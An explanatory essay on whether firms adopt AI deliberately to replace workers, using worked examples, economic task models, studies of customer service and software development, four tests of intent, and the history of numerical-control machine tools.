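# Is AI-driven job automation a deliberate investment strategy, and what would show it?

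## What the claim says

Job automation means using a machine or program to do work that a firm used to pay people for. Older examples include looms, assembly robots and cash machines. Since about 2023, most of the argument has been about generative AI systems such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. These systems write text and computer code, answer questions and, when a firm sets them up as "agents", carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Many firms now use them, and some of those firms have also cut jobs or left vacancies unfilled. People disagree about how the job cuts and unfilled vacancies are connected to AI.

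On one account, firms buy AI because they want a smaller payroll. But they may also buy it to get more done, and find afterwards that they need fewer people. They may be cutting costs as they would have done without AI. Or they may blame AI for cuts they made for other reasons, which critics call AI-washing. Any of these can produce the same headline, and the explanation may differ between competitors.

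### One support team

A hypothetical retailer has 100 customer support workers who each resolve 200 queries a week, or 20,000 in total. A worker reads the message, looks up the account, decides whether to grant a refund, writes the reply, logs the case and sometimes calms an upset customer. Each of these units of work is a task, and together they make up the job. Economists who study automation mostly start from tasks. As *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) summarises the approach, a new technology changes the cost of some tasks, and firms then adjust their mix of labour and capital.

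Suppose the retailer installs a chatbot that answers 2,400 of the simplest queries a week from start to finish. This is automation, because a program takes over a task that a person did. If the retailer instead installs an assistant that drafts replies for support workers to correct and send, that is augmentation, because a person still does the task, but better or faster. The economists Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied the phased introduction of such an assistant in a large support operation. The assistant raised the number of issues workers resolved per hour by about 14%, according to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field study of customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, reviews the same research and notes that less experienced workers gained more than others. Issues resolved per hour is a measure of labour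 productivity, which means output per worker or per hour worked.

With a 14% gain, each of the retailer's workers resolves 228 queries a week, so 20,000 queries need 88 people. The chatbot leaves 17,600 queries for humans, which at 200 each also need 88 people. This assumes that the simple queries took as long as the rest, which slightly overstates the work the chatbot saves. If the retailer then runs the team with 88 people, both cases are labour replacement, meaning that it uses less human work for a given output because AI does some of it. So "augmentation" does not mean that everybody keeps their job. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), which classifies tasks by how technology could affect them, counts a task as open to augmentation only if the technology's help would noticeably reduce the human labour that the task needs.

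Automating a task also doesn't always remove a job, since the retailer can fill the freed hours with other work. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) distinguishes between changes in which jobs firms advertise and changes in what those jobs contain. Changes in job content are common in customer service. In a survey of 321 customer-service leaders published by the research firm Gartner (2026), 85% were adding tasks and responsibilities to frontline roles.

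This matters when reading figures on how businesses use AI. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) includes data on firms that build Claude into their own software. It classes 77% of these firms' exchanges with Claude as automation, mostly cases where a complete task was handed over, and 12% as augmentation. In Anthropic's ordinary chat application, the split was nearly even. The transcripts show how a person and a program divided a piece of work, but not whether the firm used to pay somebody for it or whether that person still has a job, so the 77% does not measure how many workers were replaced.

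The last term is labour share, the part of a firm's income (or, where stated, of its costs) that goes to workers. Suppose the support team costs $4 million a year in wages and $1 million in everything else, so labour's share of its costs is 80%. The AI system adds $240,000 a year. If the retailer cuts the team to 88 people, wages fall to $3.52 million and labour's share falls to about 74%. If it keeps all 100, the share still falls to about 76%, because the AI system adds a cost that isn't wages. A falling labour share alone is therefore weak evidence that anyone has lost work.

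### Layoffs, attrition and slower hiring

A firm can reduce its use of labour in three ways. The retailer could lay off 12 people next month. It could instead rely on attrition. If 24 people a year resign or retire and it replaces none of them, the team will shrink to 88 in six months. Or, if its business is growing, it could keep the team at 100. Once queries reach 22,800 a week, the retailer would need 114 people without the assistant but only 100 with it, so it has 14 fewer jobs than it otherwise would, even though its headcount hasn't fallen.

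Firms seem to prefer cutting hiring over laying people off. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described reduced hiring but few layoffs. Two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, and only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position, according to Neely (2026), in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*. Most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed, and about a third came from leaving posts empty after people resigned. One company cut the number of document reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%. Ten companies hired more people because of AI, mainly to roll out the tools.

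These are a vendor's own customers, and the researchers chose them for range, not to represent the economy, as Faisal (2026) points out in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*. But a much larger survey with a representative sample suggests the same thing. *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), covers answers from nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. More than 90% said AI had not affected employment over the past three years. On average, they expected employment to fall by 0.7% over the next three, with about two-thirds of the fall coming from reduced hiring.

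Customer service, where one would expect AI to replace workers early, shows a similar preference. In Gartner's autumn 2025 survey of 321 leaders, 63% were shrinking frontline staff gradually through attrition, while 31% had made layoffs in response to AI or planned to by early 2027. An earlier release on the same survey (Gartner, 2025) reported that only 20% had already reduced staffing because of AI, while 55% had kept staffing stable and handled more customers, which is the retailer's third route. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports a later Gartner survey of 275 leaders, in which 45% had a hiring freeze, 39% were moving support workers to other business units and 20% were using forced reductions. Some of those freezes may have little to do with AI, since firms also stop hiring when business is poor.

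Layoffs are the only job cuts that make news. In *Uber lays off 10 percent of its customer service team*, Moon (2026) could report the date and size of Uber's July 2026 cut. When a company doesn't advertise a vacancy, there is no date or number to report. A hiring freeze also needs no announcement or consultation, and as Neely observes, there is nobody to push back. Cuts to contractors are nearly as hard to see. Many of the companies that Anthropic studied had cut back on contractors, especially offshore ones, and few of those people would appear in a count of the client company's layoffs.

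A tally of announced cuts, such as the 180,000 or so that one outplacement firm has linked to AI since May 2023, can understate AI's effect because it misses jobs that firms never filled, and overstate it because it includes cuts that would have happened anyway. Lisa Simon, chief economist at the workforce-data company Revelio Labs, said in a Financial Times article carried by The Irish Times that AI is enabling much of the decline in hiring, but that she does not find the big layoff announcements credible.

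### Whose investment strategy?

"Investment strategy" could refer to either of two sets of investors. One is the adopters, the firms that use AI. On this reading, the retailer's board approves $240,000 a year for AI because it expects to take $480,000 off the payroll. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, described something close to this to the Financial Times. She said more and more boards are ordering managers to automate large parts of customer service, which companies have traditionally seen as a "cost centre". The usual example is the business-software company Salesforce. According to Customer Experience Dive, it went from about 9,000 support staff to about 5,000, and its chief executive, Marc Benioff, credited AI agents with handling millions of conversations.

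The other set is the developers, meaning the firms that build and sell AI, and their investors. The claim about them is that they put money into models and data centres because they expect to sell a substitute for labour. According to Fortune (2025), Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research underlies much of modern AI, said that one main way the industry would recover roughly a trillion dollars of spending on data centres and chips would be by selling AI that does workers' jobs much more cheaply. He concluded that "these guys are really betting on AI replacing a lot of workers".

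Hinton is an outside critic, but some financiers talk the same way. Sebastian Duesterhoeft, a partner at Lightspeed Venture Partners, said that AI "captures labour spend" rather than competing for IT budgets as ordinary business software does. The Decoder's *Investors believe AI will replace labor costs instead of just software* links that reasoning to the funding round that valued Anthropic at $350 billion. According to reports in August 2026, Anthropic would tell investors that its potential market was worth more than $30 trillion, about the size of US GDP. Analysts called the figure as much marketing as mathematics, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's $30 trillion market size estimate*. A number that large suggests ambitions well beyond software budgets, but it does not show how much of the money would have to come out of wages.

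The writer Cory Doctorow combines the two readings in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes. He says AI companies promise investors that a boss will replace a worker with AI, keep half the worker's salary and give the other half to the AI company. The retailer's deal has the same split, since it saves $480,000 in wages and pays half of that, $240,000, to the developer.

But the developer collects the same $240,000 if the retailer keeps all 100 people and answers 22,800 queries. The developer's investors may have bet on replacement even though the customer never intended any. By Faisal's account, Anthropic's customers described something similar, saying that most of their uses of AI paid off through higher output rather than lower costs. A retailer could also download a free model, whose maker never planned to profit from replacing other firms' workers, and use it to cut 12 jobs. Statements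 to investors are therefore good evidence of what developers hope to sell, but not of why their customers buy. Developers also have a motive to exaggerate replacement. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that AI companies benefit from the fear of it, and that a pause in hiring is not the same as mass layoffs caused by AI.

### The adopter's version in four premises

The claim about adopters is really several claims, and evidence for one of them often gets passed off as evidence for the rest. It needs all of these:

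1. Firms commit real money to AI.
2. They expect a main part of the return to come from needing fewer people.
3. They choose this over other uses of AI.
4. AI causes the fall in jobs that follows.

The premise about money needs testing because a firm can use AI without investing much in it. In the NBER survey, 69% of firms used AI, but the executives who answered spent an average of only about an hour and a half a week using it themselves. A firm can count as a user without having an investment strategy, for example if it only pays for a few chatbot subscriptions.

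The firm's expectations are those in its business case at the time of the decision. Few boards have only one motive, so the claim is about "a main part" of the return rather than all of it. The programmer Kent Beck disputes the sales pitch that a firm should stop paying $1 million in salaries and pay $100,000 for an AI service instead. His *The Pinhole View of AI Value* lists four ways an investment can raise a company's value: lower costs, the same costs later, more revenue, or the same revenue sooner. Replacing workers belongs under the first. A retailer that bought the assistant to shorten waiting times, and so keep more customers, was seeking revenue.

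Cutting jobs is a choice only if the employer had an alternative. Eric Keller, an analyst at Gartner, says that once AI has taken over simple work, service managers can either do the same work at lower cost or move people into roles that AI cannot fill and that customers value. If the retailer had useful work for its 12 spare people and let them go anyway, it chose replacement. The same departures are much weaker evidence of its preferences if demand was flat and it had nothing else for them to do.

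The premise about causation concerns what happened, while the others concern what a firm wanted. A firm may cut staff in the sincere belief that AI will do the work, and then find that it cannot. In the survey of 275 service leaders, 7% said that their organisations had rehired people after earlier reductions and 11% planned to. Kathy Ross, another Gartner analyst, told Gibson that firms fall into this trap when they cut staff based on expected rather than demonstrated results. In such a firm, the belief in AI caused the layoffs, although AI never replaced the workers. Another firm would have cut the jobs anyway. Carl-Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at the Oxford Internet Institute, suspects that companies attributed many of the recent cuts to AI to "impress" investors. Telling these firms apart requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened to the same firm without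 AI, which press releases do not provide.

### Why the answer matters

If firms replace workers because current prices and rules make it profitable, a government can change those prices and rules. It could shift taxes away from wages or fund tools that make support workers better at their jobs. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI research. Drawing on work by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, it treats the direction of technical change as dependent on incentives. It proposes changing one of those incentives, the benchmarks on which developers compete, so that they measure how much value people and AI produce together.

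If the job losses are mostly a by-product of productivity gains that firms wanted for other reasons, steering is harder to justify, because a policy that discouraged the losses would also discourage some of the gains. The more natural response is to help the people who lose out, with income support or retraining. And if "AI" is mostly a label for layoffs that have other causes, a policy aimed at AI would not address those causes.

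The first sort of policy can work even if firms don't cut jobs deliberately. A retailer that shrinks from 100 people to 88 without planning to still responds to hourly labour costs. But intention is a clue to how strongly firms would respond. If a tax change halves the payroll savings from AI, a board that bought it for those savings will reconsider, but one that bought it to serve more customers probably will not.

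How jobs disappear also matters here. Redundancy pay and retraining for laid-off staff would reach the 12 people the retailer dismissed, but not the 14 it never hired, who have no way of knowing that they would have got the jobs.

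## How replacing workers differs from raising productivity

The retailer's support team had a fixed number of queries to answer, so any saving in work meant it needed fewer people. Most firms, by contrast, sell what their workers produce, and when production gets cheaper they can cut prices and sell more, which takes more work. The number of jobs AI removes from such a firm depends on both how much work it takes over and how much cheaper it makes the product.

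### The task model

Economists usually separate these forces with a model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in which a firm gives each task to whichever worker or machine does it most cheaply. Suppose a proofreader earns $30 an hour and checks ten pages in that time, so each page costs $3. If software can check pages to the same standard for $3.50 each, the proofreader keeps the task, but if that price drops to $2.50, the firm gives the task to the software.

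Automating a task has two opposite effects on the demand for workers. Demand falls because a machine now does what people did, which is called the displacement effect. Demand rises when lower costs lead to more output, because people still do the other tasks and there is now more of that work. This is the productivity effect. Over longer periods, firms also invent new tasks, such as programming industrial machinery. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call this the reinstatement effect. They attributed the slow growth of US employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth than in earlier decades.

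In the model, automation always lowers labour's share of income, while new tasks for people always raise both that share and wages. Tools that make people better at their existing tasks are harder to classify. In *Tasks At Work*, Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) give the example of a better drill, which makes a worker more productive only at drilling. If customers don't want many more holes, firms need fewer hours of drilling and the driller's wage can fall. So they warn against assuming that a technology which "augments" workers must raise their pay.

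They also estimated the effects of the two main forces by comparing 500 groups of US workers between 1980 and 2016. When a group lost 10% of its tasks to automation, its wages fell by 12% relative to other groups and its hours worked per person fell by 8.2%. When a group gained 10% in new tasks, its relative wages rose by 8.5% and its hours by 26%. These comparisons between groups leave out effects that automation had on everyone, such as making goods cheaper. The period also ended before generative AI.

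Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so" technology for automation that displaces workers but saves little. Their standard examples are supermarket self-checkout and automated telephone menus. At a self-checkout till, the customer does the scanning without pay, so the scanning itself is no more efficient. In an article published by the World Economic Forum (2020), Acemoglu described such systems as "cost-saving devices for firms that just reduce their costs a little bit". The firm gets the full displacement effect but almost no productivity effect, so it has no reason to hire anyone for other work.

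### A translation agency and a bookkeeping firm

A hypothetical translation agency shows how much the two outcomes can differ. It has 100 workers and no costs except wages. It gives its translators a free AI assistant, and each now finishes 25% more pages a day at the same quality. Output per worker rises by a factor of A, which here is 1.25. Wages haven't changed, so the cost per page falls by 20%, to 1/A of what it was. The agency passes the whole saving on to its customers.

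How many more pages the customers order depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If e is constant, cutting the price to 1/A of its old level multiplies sales by A^e. But each worker now produces A times as much. The number of workers the agency needs therefore changes by the factor

A^e ÷ A = A^(e − 1)

With e = 0.5, the agency needs about 89 of its 100 workers. With e = 1, the new orders take up exactly the time the assistant saved, so all 100 stay. With e = 2, the agency needs 125. The same assistant can shrink or enlarge the staff, depending entirely on how much more customers order.

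Suppose a bookkeeping firm also has 100 workers, no costs except wages, and e = 1. It buys an AI system that takes over data entry and invoice matching, the work of 20 of them, for 95% of what those 20 people cost. If one worker's pay is one unit, the firm's old output cost 100 units. The same output now costs 99, with 80 going to wages and 19 to the AI. The price falls by 1%, sales rise by about 1%, and the firm needs 80 × 1.01 workers, or about 81.

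| With e = 1 | Both at the start | Translation agency | Bookkeeping firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 125 | 101 |
| Workers | 100 | 100 | 81 |
| Output per worker | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Cost per unit of output | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Labour's share of cost | 100% | 100% | 81% |

At the bookkeeping firm, the displacement effect removes 20 jobs and the productivity effect brings back fewer than one. Even if customers were more responsive to price, few more jobs would return, because the price falls by only 1%. For the firm to keep all 100 workers, e would have to be about 22, meaning that a 1% price cut would raise sales by more than a fifth.

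Output per worker rises by 25% at both the translation business and the bookkeeping firm, so a finance chief at either could report that AI has raised productivity. The two differ in cost per unit, labour's share of cost, and task content, meaning what people and machines each do. The translators still translate, whereas nobody at the bookkeeping firm matches invoices any more.

### What happens when the assumptions change

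The calculation assumes that firms pass all their savings on to customers. If the translation agency kept its old price, it would sell no extra pages and need only 80 workers, whatever the elasticity. If it passed on half the saving, it would need about 89 (with e = 1). A good tool can therefore eliminate as many jobs as a so-so one when the owners keep the gain. In that case, it also matters which labour share is measured. At the old price, labour would still make up 100% of the agency's costs, but its share of the agency's income would fall to 80%, because the other 20% would be profit. National statistics measure the share of income, so the agency would look much like the bookkeeping firm in them.

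Elasticity also depends on what competitors do. If only one agency cuts its price, its sales may rise a lot because it takes orders from its rivals. When every agency gets the same assistant, none gains an advantage over the others, so the relevant elasticity is that of total demand for translation, which is usually lower.

The results also depend on the price of the tool, which the example set at zero. If the translation assistant cost 5% of the wage bill, the agency would keep about 95 of its workers with e = 1. If it cost 23.75%, the cost of a page would fall by only 1%, the agency would keep 81 workers, and every figure in its column of the table would match the bookkeeping firm's. Conversely, if the bookkeeping system did the 20 workers' tasks for 5% of their pay instead of 95%, unit cost would fall by 19% and the firm would keep about 99 people. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) make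 a related point in a footnote to *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. In their model of software production, augmentation and automation would have identical effects on output if using AI cost nothing, and the cost of using it distinguishes them.

The two financial measures reliably identify so-so automation, where the AI costs nearly as much as the workers did, but they cannot by themselves establish that a machine took over a task. Establishing that requires a record of who did the work before and who or what does it now.

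Even that record will often be mixed. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) model firms as choosing how much to automate. A fairly accurate AI system may be cheap to build, but the last few percentage points of accuracy cost far more. It is therefore often cheapest to automate part of a task and pay people to do the rest, and Li and colleagues argue that many firms will stay with partial automation. They applied the model to computer vision, software that interprets images. A firm that had to develop its own system would find it worth automating work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for tasks such software could help with, mostly through partial automation. A system shared between many firms would cover much more, because they would split the development cost.

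### A company that ordered a doubling

Software development is a good test of the distinction because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves detailed records. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months. The measure was the number of pull requests each engineer got merged per month. A pull request is a batch of code changes that a developer submits for review before it joins the main program.

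*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, the study compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, and used developers whose AI use hadn't changed to remove company-wide trends. Its main estimate is that using AI multiplied output by 1.46. The rest of the increase reached all developers at the same time, and AI may have caused some of that too, for example through better models that everyone used.

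The evidence suggests that developers did not split the same work into smaller pieces, even though a public target encourages this. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than pull requests overall. Developers worked slightly more days, but this explains at most a fifth of the gain.

The company resembles the translation agency on cost. Its spending on its main AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. If a developer cost $12,000 a month, a figure used here only for illustration, the cost of a pull request would have fallen from about $566 to $290, and wages would still make up 93% of it.

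In task content, the company looks more like the bookkeeping firm. By the end of the period, it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI, up from almost none. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Yet the company doesn't seem to have needed fewer programmers. Total pull requests rose 3.1 times while pull requests per developer rose 2.09 times, so the number of people submitting code must have grown by about half, though some of the additional people may have been managers returning to coding.

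The people who still reviewed code became the bottleneck. The number of reviewers grew only by a factor of 1.5, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The share of pull requests that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The company reversed no larger a share of its changes than before, which counts against a sudden collapse in quality, but slower damage could take years to appear. The data available to He and colleagues did not cover releases or what the extra code was worth. Without that information, nobody can convert the cost of a pull request into the cost of the software, and customers respond to the software's price.

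### From code to finished software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. Successive generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, together raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%. The number of projects that developers worked on rose by only 50%, and the number of releases (packaged versions ready for use) by 30%.

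The gain shrank again when the software reached the public. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. But total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase in the app stores that Demirer and colleagues tracked, and the share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Either many of the extra apps were poor or people had no attention to spare for them, and the data don't show which.

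They argue that the gain shrinks because production happens in stages, and people still do some of them. Code is of little use until somebody has reviewed, tested and launched it. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the output of one stage and human effort at the next is about 0.25. (This elasticity, which is different from e, measures how easily one input can replace another. A value near zero means that the two must be used in nearly fixed proportions.) By their estimates, even an unlimited supply of free code would raise output at the next stage by at most 59% if people put in no more effort there. They acknowledge that the model is highly simplified, but it fits the pattern for autocomplete well.

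This makes a large difference to any forecast of jobs. Suppose a software firm has 100 developers, passes all its savings on to customers and gets its AI tools for free. If it measures A by coding activity, A is 2.8, and with e = 0.5 it would expect to need only 60 developers. If it measures A by releases, A is 1.3 and it would expect to need 88. With e = 2, the two forecasts would be 280 and 130. Measuring the wrong output exaggerates job losses when e is below 1 and job gains when e is above 1. A firm that cut its staff based on coding figures might have to rehire, as some customer-service departments did.

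These percentages will soon be out of date. The developers in the study adopted their tools no later than December 2025 and chose to do so rather than being assigned at random, and the data cover public code but not businesses' internal software. The bottleneck also moves. Autocomplete in 2022 only helped people write lines of code, whereas later agents submitted whole pull requests on their own, and the company that He and colleagues studied went on to hand much of its reviewing to AI. As tools take over more of the development process, more of the gain should reach the finished product, and the extra output will require people for fewer tasks.

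### Replacement as a productivity gain

An obvious objection is that replacing workers is simply one way of raising productivity. The bookkeeping firm produces the same accounts at lower cost, and economists count producing the same thing with fewer resources as a rise in productivity.

That is correct, and it is compatible with Acemoglu's criticism of so-so technologies. He told MIT Sloan that technologies which replace workers while raising productivity "can be painful". He criticizes so-so technologies because they cause the disruption without much of the gain. The translation agency, too, needs 20% less human work for each page than it did before.

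Despite this objection, output per worker is still a poor measure of productivity here. The bookkeeping firm's productivity has risen by 1% when measured against everything it pays for. The reported gain is 25% because the firm now buys data entry from a software company instead of from its employees, and output per worker counts only the employees. Sending the work to an outside contractor would have produced much the same figure. With e = 1, customers still spend 100 units in total, but about 19 of those units now go to the AI supplier instead of to wages.

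The size of the saving also affects what a firm has to do to benefit from its purchase. If the bookkeeping firm kept its 20 spare workers and had nothing else for them to do, producing the same output as before would cost 119 units instead of 100. The system pays for itself only if those workers leave or take on other work that the firm needs. The translation agency's assistant can pay for itself without anyone leaving, as long as the agency gets enough orders.

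## What makes replacement deliberate, and what would show it

The bookkeeping firm had to think about staff numbers before buying its system, but the translation agency did not. If both employ fewer people two years later, a count of their staff won't show which of them planned the reduction.

### Intended and foreseen job losses

Philosophers distinguish what people intend from what they expect. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, one bomber kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve, while another attacks a military target knowing that just as many civilians will die. Only the first bomber intends the deaths, because they are the means to the goal. By the same reasoning, a firm replaces workers deliberately if it expects the AI to pay for itself partly by reducing the need for human work. The replacement is still deliberate if the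 firm's ultimate goal is profit, as it is for most firms. An executive's sincere regret about job losses is no evidence that the firm didn't intend them, since a surgeon who amputates a leg to save a patient's life intends to remove the leg and can still regret it.

The U.S. Supreme Court drew a similar distinction in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts ranked military veterans, the great majority of them men, above all other qualified applicants for civil service jobs. A lower court held that the effect on women was too inevitable to be unintended. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that purpose means choosing a course at least partly "because of" its effects, not merely "in spite of" them. The ruling is about discrimination by a state and sets no standard for firms that buy software, but the distinction fits their decisions well. A retailer that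 buys an AI assistant to save 12 salaries does so because of the job losses, whereas one that buys it to shorten waiting times, knowing that 12 jobs will probably go, does so in spite of them.

Job losses can also come from a decision made after the investment. A firm may buy AI with no plan to cut staff, notice a year later that people have time to spare, and take the opportunity to let some of them go. In AI-washing, a firm uses AI only as a pretext for job cuts.

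A firm that plans to save $480,000 on payroll also plans the replacement, because the saving is money it no longer pays to people. A finance director might object that the firm wanted lower costs, not fewer workers. This objection raises what philosophers call the problem of closeness, which is that some harms are so closely tied to the means that it is hard to call them side effects. Philosophers have no agreed solution, but payroll is one of the easier cases.

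Judgments about intent can also be biased. The philosopher Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. Someone who dislikes layoffs will therefore tend to think they were planned, while an investor sees them as an unfortunate consequence. One remedy is to decide which questions to ask before looking at the firm.

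### Four tests

1. Would the firm still have bought the AI if headcount had to stay fixed?
2. Did the approved business case include a labour saving?
3. Did the firm consider alternatives that kept the workers, and reject them?
4. Does the firm reward managers for lower headcount?

The fixed-headcount test comes closest to the definition of deliberate replacement, but it depends on a hypothetical situation. The best substitute is to remove the labour saving from the business case and calculate whether the purchase still pays. For a growing firm, headcount must be fixed at the number of people it would have employed without AI. Otherwise, the retailer that handles 22,800 queries with 100 people would be classed as having no interest in replacement, even if it bought the assistant to avoid hiring 14 more.

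A labour saving in the business case is easier to check, but firms often list one out of habit. In *Forces of Production*, a history of automated machine tools first published in 1984, Noble (2011) cites US government investigators who examined how firms justified buying them. Direct labour was usually the largest saving listed, but the figures often had no support, and managers could easily adjust them until the purchase looked worthwhile. Firms also rarely checked afterwards whether they had made the savings. A listed labour saving may therefore show only what the finance department likes to see. It is stronger evidence of deliberate replacement if the board also cut the posts from the next year's staffing budget.

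The question about alternatives comes from the same philosophical tradition as the two bombers. People who regret causing a harm should look for less harmful ways to reach their goal, and the political theorist Michael Walzer argues that they must accept some sacrifice to do so. Rejecting an alternative is evidence of intent only if the alternative would have worked about as well. The strongest evidence is a firm paying extra to have fewer workers. Noble cites the economist Michael Piore, who surveyed 18 plants and 11 corporate headquarters and found that manufacturing engineers distrusted hourly labour and replaced it with machines whenever they had the discretion. One engineer told Piore that he would "mechanize anyway" even if labour were slightly cheaper.

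Rewards for lower headcount show only a motive. A manager whose bonus depends on shrinking their team has a reason to cut jobs with or without AI.

### Four invented firms

An insurer has 200 claims handlers, and about 30 of them leave each year. It buys an AI system for $2 million a year. In its business case, the insurer assumes that for two years it won't replace anyone who leaves, which by the end of that period saves 60 salaries of $70,000, or $4.2 million a year. It also assumes that faster settlement is worth another $0.5 million. The board turns down a proposal to move the spare handlers to fraud investigation, and the insurer lays nobody off.

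An engineering consultancy with 80 drafters pays $0.8 million a year for a drawing tool so that it can bid for bigger projects. It expects $1.5 million a year in extra profit from those projects. It also notes in its business case that ten drafters may become surplus, which would save $0.6 million. It offers all ten retraining. Four accept and six leave.

A textbook publisher buys AI to publish new editions a term earlier. A year later, a new finance director sees that the 60 editors have time to spare and lays off 15 of them.

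A travel company hires 400 people during a boom. When bookings fall, it lays off 300 people and attributes the layoffs to AI in a press release. Its entire AI budget is $150,000 for software that helps staff draft emails.

| | Would buy with headcount fixed | Labour saving in business case | Rejected an alternative that kept workers | Rewards lower headcount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | No | Yes, the main benefit | Yes | Yes |
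| Consultancy | Yes | Yes, a smaller benefit | No | No |
| Publisher, at purchase | Yes | No | No | No |
| Travel company | Yes | No | None considered | Yes |

Without the labour savings, the insurer's system would lose $1.5 million a year, while the consultancy's would still gain $0.7 million. The insurer is the clearest case of deliberate replacement among the four, but a tally of layoffs would leave it out and place the travel company near the top, even though AI replaced none of the travel company's workers.

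Relying on a single test would lead to mistakes. The travel company rewards managers for lower headcount, as the insurer does, and the consultancy's business case also includes a labour saving. The publisher made two decisions, which should be judged separately. It bought AI without intending to replace editors, but the finance director then used it to replace them. If the publisher buys a second system for its proofreaders and counts on the same result, replacement will have become its investment strategy.

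### Numerical control and record-playback

Real firms rarely leave such clear records. Perhaps the best-documented dispute about motives for automation concerns machine tools, such as the lathes and milling machines that cut metal parts. After the Second World War, engineers had two ways to automate them. With record-playback, a skilled machinist made the first part by hand while a tape recorded the machine's movements, and the machine then repeated them. With numerical control, a programmer in an office worked from the drawing and wrote out every movement as coded instructions. Numerical control was meant to do without the machinist whom record-playback needed for each new program.

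A strike closed every General Electric (GE) plant in 1946, and the company later acknowledged that the union had won. In 1947, GE demonstrated a record-playback system that reproduced movements to within a thousandth of an inch. It stopped promoting the system after 1949, when it accepted a multi-million-dollar order for numerical control equipment. Noble argues that managers rejected record-playback mainly because it left control of production with the machinists.

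He has direct testimony for this. Earl Troup, who worked on industrial applications at GE, said that numerical control put the machine in management's hands, and asked, "why shouldn't we have control over it?" Orrin Livingston, a consulting engineer on the project, recalled that with numerical control managers had "no need to get your hands dirty, or argue". Another GE engineer remembered Bethlehem Steel asking for an automatic grinding machine because its operators were limiting output to a set number of steel rolls a day. Most of this testimony is recollection, some of it from about thirty years later. But a designer of numerical control systems complained at the time that manual programming did not contribute to close control by management. Managers did stand to lose control under manual programming. In a British study of 1968, machinists kept control of the work, and their old pay scale,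 only where firms used record-playback or other manual programming.

The rejection of record-playback is, however, weaker evidence that firms wanted fewer workers than it first appears. It is better evidence that they wanted to depend less on the workers they had. Its promoters also sold it as a way to need fewer skilled people, and one GE manager called it a "multiplier for the few outstanding machinists". Customers were choosing between two machines that both saved skilled labour, but record-playback left the remaining machinists with more power.

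One objection is that numerical control was simply better. GE's system copied any error in the template used for recording, and added mechanical errors during both recording and playback. It could do only what a machinist could already do by hand, which ruled out the very complex shapes that the US Air Force wanted for aircraft. Visitors to the demonstrations worried about its 200 or so electronic tubes. GE sold only one system, which soon ran on tapes made by a computer.

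Noble answers that a machinist could do more than 90% of metalworking, and that GE stopped paying for the project before its engineers could fix the faults. Numerical control had worse problems. In 1959 the machines stood idle about 80% of the time because they broke down and programmers could not supply enough tapes. Numerical control survived because the Air Force paid for its development and expected its contractors to use it.

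That reply weakens the argument from technical merit, but it also suggests an alternative to Noble's explanation. A rich customer that needed complex parts and hardly cared about cost would have favoured numerical control whatever it thought of machinists. *David F. Noble* (2011), an obituary in *Technology and Culture*, says most scholarly reviews of the book were positive. It also reports that the labour historian David Brody accused Noble of dogmatism, and that the historian Merritt Roe Smith complained that Noble had set aside economic explanations in favour of social and political ones.

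The firms that bought the machines mostly gave technical reasons. For *Technology and Management*, a doctoral thesis at McGill University, Lewis interviewed production managers at 60 engineering and metalworking firms in Quebec and Ontario. They said their firms first adopted numerical control mainly to make complex or very precise parts, meet rising demand, or fulfil particular contracts. They hardly ever mentioned the cost or defiance of skilled workers, and Lewis found no clear trend towards lower skills. But in his tables for the 16 small firms, shortages of skilled labour or its rising cost tied with contracts and demand as the leading reason. Lewis's category doesn't separate shortage from cost, though, and a firm that can't find skilled workers has a different motive from one that wants to get rid of them.

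Even a technical reason can include a view about workers. One manager praised the machines for their consistency, saying that "NC programmes don't have hangovers, moods or quarrels with the wife". The manager expected to get this consistency by replacing the machinist.

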